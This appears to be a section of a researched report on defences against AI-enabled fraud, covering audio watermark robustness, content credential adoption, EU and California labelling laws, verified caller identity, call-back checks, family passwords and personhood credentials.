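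Compression in live calls can damage audio watermarks much more than ordinary file compression does. *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (2025) reports that MP3 compression left four of five watermarks fully detectable at a false alarm rate of 1%. But in tests for *StreamMark* (2026), a widely used watermark called AudioSeal scored 57% after compression with Opus, a common format for internet calls. If the score measures correct bits, guessing would give 50%. AudioSeal's separate detector doesn't need to read the message, so it may do better than the 4% in the table. The paper's own watermark scored over 99%, so a watermark designed for calls can survive Opus compression.

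Noise can also make watermarks harder to detect. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) tested recordings with added white noise at a hundredth of the power of the sound. AudioSeal's detector caught 52% of marked recordings and WavMark's caught 6.6%, both without false alarms. The detector for the researchers' own watermark, DeltaMark, caught 99.7% but also flagged 15.1% of unmarked recordings.

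A detector may find a watermark but fail to recover the message it carries. After the same researchers removed all sound above 750 Hz, a harsher cut than a phone line makes, AudioSeal's detector still caught 99.5% of marked recordings but recovered the full message from only 3%. A bank could manage without the message if it only wants to know whether a voice is synthetic, but investigators would need it to identify the account that generated the voice.

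A phone company also wouldn't know which watermark to look for. In *VoxWatermark*, Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a general detector on six kinds of watermark and tested it on three others. In one test it passed 98% of unmarked clips but caught only 9% of marked ones. With common distortions such as background noise, it told the two apart little better than chance. The alternative is to run each watermark's own detector on every call.

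Some tools remove watermarks more effectively than noise does. *CochlearMark* (2026) reports that one such tool erased all five audio watermarks it was tested on, including the researchers' own. Sedaghati and colleagues also describe the opposite attack, adding a false watermark to a genuine recording. A fraudster could use this to make a bank's real voicemail look AI-generated, or to discredit a recording of the fraudster's own call.

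Keeping a watermarking method secret makes both attacks harder. IPTC notes that outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a published watermark, so Adobe's open watermark, TrustMark, protects only against accidental loss of metadata. But secrecy rules out a single open standard like those for email, so anyone checking a file has to query each company separately.

### How often the labels appear

By mid-2026, OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft were all adding Content Credentials to AI-generated media. Canon, Sony, Leica and Nikon had released cameras that could sign pictures, and Google had added support to its Pixel phones. TikTok checked uploads for credentials that identify AI content, and YouTube used them to label videos that came from a camera.

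Most pictures still have no content credentials. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that an automated check of images on the web in July 2026 found them on 15 of 6,845, or 0.22%. The share was about 0.1% in the spring, but the increase is only about ten images.

Platforms often fail to label AI media even when the AI company has tagged it. In early 2026, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 posts, or 33%. Every platform except Instagram has improved since then.

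Some failures happened because companies tag content in different ways. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) reports that Meta's AI tool writes a different kind of tag, which Instagram recognised on some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet its image tool did not appear to add Content Credentials.

These audits probably overestimate how often a platform would label a scammer's deepfake, because the journalist did nothing to hide that the content was AI-made and used tools from large companies that had promised to cooperate.

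### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, video and audio it produces, according to *AI Act update* (2026) from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The update also lists a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. It is too early to measure the effect.

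The European Commission (2026) reported that by 18 November, 266 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Resemble.ai, which sells voice cloning. ElevenLabs, one of Resemble.ai's best-known competitors, was not on the list, but the legal duty applies whether or not a company signs.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, and the state rewrote it within two months. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains the new version, in force since 30 September:

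- It covers any generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, not only those with more than a million monthly users.
- Companies must embed a hidden mark in AI-made images, video and audio, as far as technically feasible, and the mark must be extremely difficult to remove.
- They must provide a free tool that checks for their own marks.
- They no longer have to offer users a visible label.

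California's AI disclosure law doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to AI-written phishing emails. Companies that break it face penalties of $5,000 per violation per day, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

From 1 January 2027, large platforms must also detect signed provenance data and show it to users. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the final text, which also bans platforms from knowingly stripping that data where they can avoid it. That ban should prevent losses of provenance data like LinkedIn's. Websites that distribute AI models must also stop knowingly offering models that don't add the hidden mark. This could affect downloaded models, which are otherwise hard to regulate, but a scammer could still get one from a website outside California's reach. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must let users add provenance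 data to what they capture.

### Old problems in a new place

Media marks have many of the same weaknesses as email and caller ID signatures:

| Weakness | Email | Phone calls | Pictures, video and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial coverage | 3% of domains had DMARC records in 2022 | 54.8% of calls arrived signed in August 2026 | 0.22% of images in IPTC's check had credentials |
| Marks lost on the way | Mailing lists edit messages and break the signature | Older links drop the signature | Websites and platforms strip the data |
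| Signers with little reason to be strict | Anyone can sign for a domain they own | Phone companies grade customers who pay them | Software signs whatever its users make |
| Valid mark on a dishonest message | A lookalike domain | A scam call from a rented number | A genuine photo with a false caption |

The last problem is especially hard to fix for media. A signing camera pointed at a screen playing a deepfake could produce a correctly signed recording of it. Content Credentials can show that a particular device or program made a file, but not that the events in it happened.

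Missing credentials are also a weak sign of a fake when most genuine media lacks them. By the odds formula for scam warnings, their absence multiplies the odds of a fake by the share of fakes without credentials divided by the share of genuine media without them. Suppose no fake has credentials. If 0.22% of genuine media has them, their absence multiplies the odds of a fake by only 1.002, which is useless as a warning. At 50% coverage it doubles the odds, and at 95% it multiplies them by 20. Even at 95% coverage, if one video in 1,000 is fake, about 98% of videos without credentials are genuine. A failed DMARC check was likewise a poor warning in 2020 because most legitimate mail failed too.

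IPTC hopes that missing credentials will eventually be enough reason to doubt a piece of media. That would require nearly everyone to have equipment that signs media and to use platforms that keep the signatures. Until then, treating unsigned media as suspect would mostly penalise people with older cameras.

Scammers can also avoid watermarks that identify media as AI-generated by using a program that doesn't add them, so laws requiring the marks mainly affect companies that obey them. Email and phone signatures don't have this weakness. Gmail, for example, can refuse unauthenticated mail whatever software the sender uses, because all mail to its users passes through its servers.

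Provenance marks could still catch some scams, since many scammers use ordinary commercial tools. A social network could also refuse video adverts without credentials, much as Gmail refused unauthenticated bulk mail. Fake celebrity endorsements of investment schemes would then be harder to run, but small businesses with older equipment would have trouble advertising, and a scammer might get past the check by filming a fake video as it plays on a screen.

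### When there is no file to check

Live calls fit the system even less well. A caller's voice arrives as a continuous stream, so the recipient has no finished file whose credentials they could inspect. IPTC reports that C2PA has published specifications for live streaming but that nobody yet uses them in production. Most audio watermarks also suit phone calls poorly. *CallShield* (2026) lists several that are built for audio with at least 12,000 samples a second and process it in segments of a second or more, whereas traditional phone audio has 8,000 samples a second. The paper also presents a watermark designed for phone audio that works in 40-millisecond segments.

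CallShield marks a genuine caller's speech so that the recipient can verify it, whereas the usual approach is to mark AI-generated speech. A scammer can't get around CallShield by choosing a different speech generator.

In *Ultrasound Watermark*, Hao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a similar system that also checks that somebody is really speaking. The caller's phone emits sound too high for people to hear and records its reflections from the moving mouth, jaw and cheeks. It uses these movements to generate a watermark for the outgoing speech. The recipient's phone checks that the watermark is valid and that the movements match the words. If a scammer plays a cloned voice into the phone, the movements should be missing or wrong.

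The system adds less than 200 milliseconds of delay and needs no extra hardware, but both people must use the same app. Hao and colleagues tested it with 22 speakers, eight phones and about two and a half hours of recordings. That is enough to show that it can work, but the recordings were far less varied than real calls. The system presumably accepts a scammer who talks in their own voice, so it protects people against voice clones of someone they know but not against a stranger posing as a police officer.

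### Verified names and bank apps

Through branded calling, businesses can already display a verified name on the recipient's phone. Numeracle told the FCC that the older caller name display is easy to spoof. The newer system, Rich Call Data, adds the caller's name, branding and reason for calling to the signed STIR/SHAKEN record. In its summary of comments to the FCC, TransNexus reports that T-Mobile and Verizon have built one version, Branded Calling ID, into their networks. Independent companies check the information before it can appear with a call. TransNexus sells branded calling, so it has a reason to praise the idea.

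In October 2025 the FCC proposed requiring phone companies to send a caller's verified identity whenever they tell a customer's phone that the call has an A, the highest grade. The rule was still a proposal in May 2026. Most calls would not qualify, because only about a third arrive with an A. If an older link in the phone network removes a call's signature, the caller's name is lost too, and a genuine call from a bank would look no different from a scam.

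If a phone company wrongly vouched for a scammer, a verified name could also make the harm worse, because people are more likely to believe "First National Bank" on the screen than an unfamiliar number. The FCC acknowledges that some branded calling depends on how well phone companies verify their callers. In April 2026 it asked for comments on rules that would require phone companies to check the identity of new and renewing customers.

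Banks can verify their own calls more reliably, because many customers already have the bank's app. Monzo's app, for example, shows whether the bank is on the phone with the customer. If someone claims to be from Monzo and the app shows no call, the customer can hang up. Android's automatic check, which ends calls from bank impostors, works on the same principle.

A bank knows about every call it makes, so nearly all its genuine calls are confirmed. By the earlier formula, an unconfirmed call claiming to be from the bank is almost certainly fake. The confirmation travels over the internet, so the phone network can't lose it. But each bank can confirm only its own calls. A scammer can pose as the police, a courier or a relative instead, and people without smartphones get no protection.

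### Call-backs and family passwords

A customer who gets a worrying call from someone claiming to be their bank can hang up and dial the number on the back of their card, which requires no special technology. Spoofing doesn't redirect outgoing calls, so the customer should reach the real bank. In Britain, people can dial 159 to reach most of the big banks, which saves them from searching online, where they might find a scammer's number.

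Call-backs also work against deepfakes, since it doesn't matter how convincing the first call was. The Arup employee could have called the chief financial officer on a known number before sending the money. A company that verifies 2,000 payment requests a year this way, at five minutes each and $35 an hour, would spend about $5,800. Preventing one business email compromise loss of average size, about $123,000 in 2025, would pay for 21 years of checks.

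The main weakness of call-backs is that people have to choose to make them, and scammers try to prevent that by saying the matter is secret or that the money will be gone in minutes. A company can require a call-back for every large payment, so that employees call even when they suspect nothing. Families have no such procedure, and someone who believes a grandchild is in danger is unlikely to pause.

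In December 2024 the FBI advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase that callers can use to prove their identity. A scammer can clone a voice from videos posted online, but the recordings won't contain a word the family has only used in private. The person receiving the call should ask for the word and never say it first, since a scammer who hears it can use it on the rest of the family.

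A password costs nothing and works on any phone, but people have to remember it, perhaps years later and in a panic. Scammers can also avoid the question by having a supposed lawyer or doctor speak for the relative, so calling the relative's usual number is a useful second check.

### Proving that someone is a person

Personhood credentials address the different problem of one scammer posing as thousands of people. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them one digital credential. When a website asks for proof, the person's phone uses cryptography to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. The website receives a code that stays the same on every visit, so it can limit each person to one account. Other websites receive different codes, so they can't compare records to track the person.

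Personhood credentials could help with scams like the free-furniture one, which took $35 per victim. A scammer banned from a marketplace today can open another account. If the marketplace required a personhood credential, the scammer would need someone else's. If renting one cost $50, the scammer would have to defraud at least two people before the marketplace closed the account to make a profit, so the benefit would depend on how quickly the marketplace acted on complaints.

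Scammers would probably find people willing to rent out a credential, as they do with bank accounts. Criminals who hold workers captive in scam compounds could use the workers' credentials. A credential also doesn't prove that its owner is honest, or even that the owner is the one typing. Someone could use it to open an account and then have a chatbot carry on the conversations.

The privacy objections are serious too. To give each person only one credential, the issuer has to identify everyone, and it may have to keep records that a government could demand or a hacker could steal. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, uses iris scans to recognise people who have already signed up. Kenya suspended it in 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans in 2024. Issuers can check official documents instead of scanning people, but some people don't have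 those documents.

Critics also worry that websites would start requiring a credential for ordinary activities, shutting out people who couldn't get one or didn't want one. The cryptography can hide a person's name from the website, but a government that controlled who received credentials could still refuse them to its opponents.

Stronger privacy also gives scammers some protection. If nobody can connect a code with a person, a marketplace can ban a fraudulent seller but can't help the police find them. Content Credentials raise the same conflict. Paul Reinitz, a consultant quoted by IPTC, says people "can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity". He suggests that a trusted organisation, such as a newspaper, could verify a source privately and then sign the material in its own name. A marketplace could similarly rely on a bank to verify its sellers and reveal a name only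 under a court order. Sellers would have to trust the bank to keep their names private, and the bank would take on some of the customer vetting that phone companies have often done badly.
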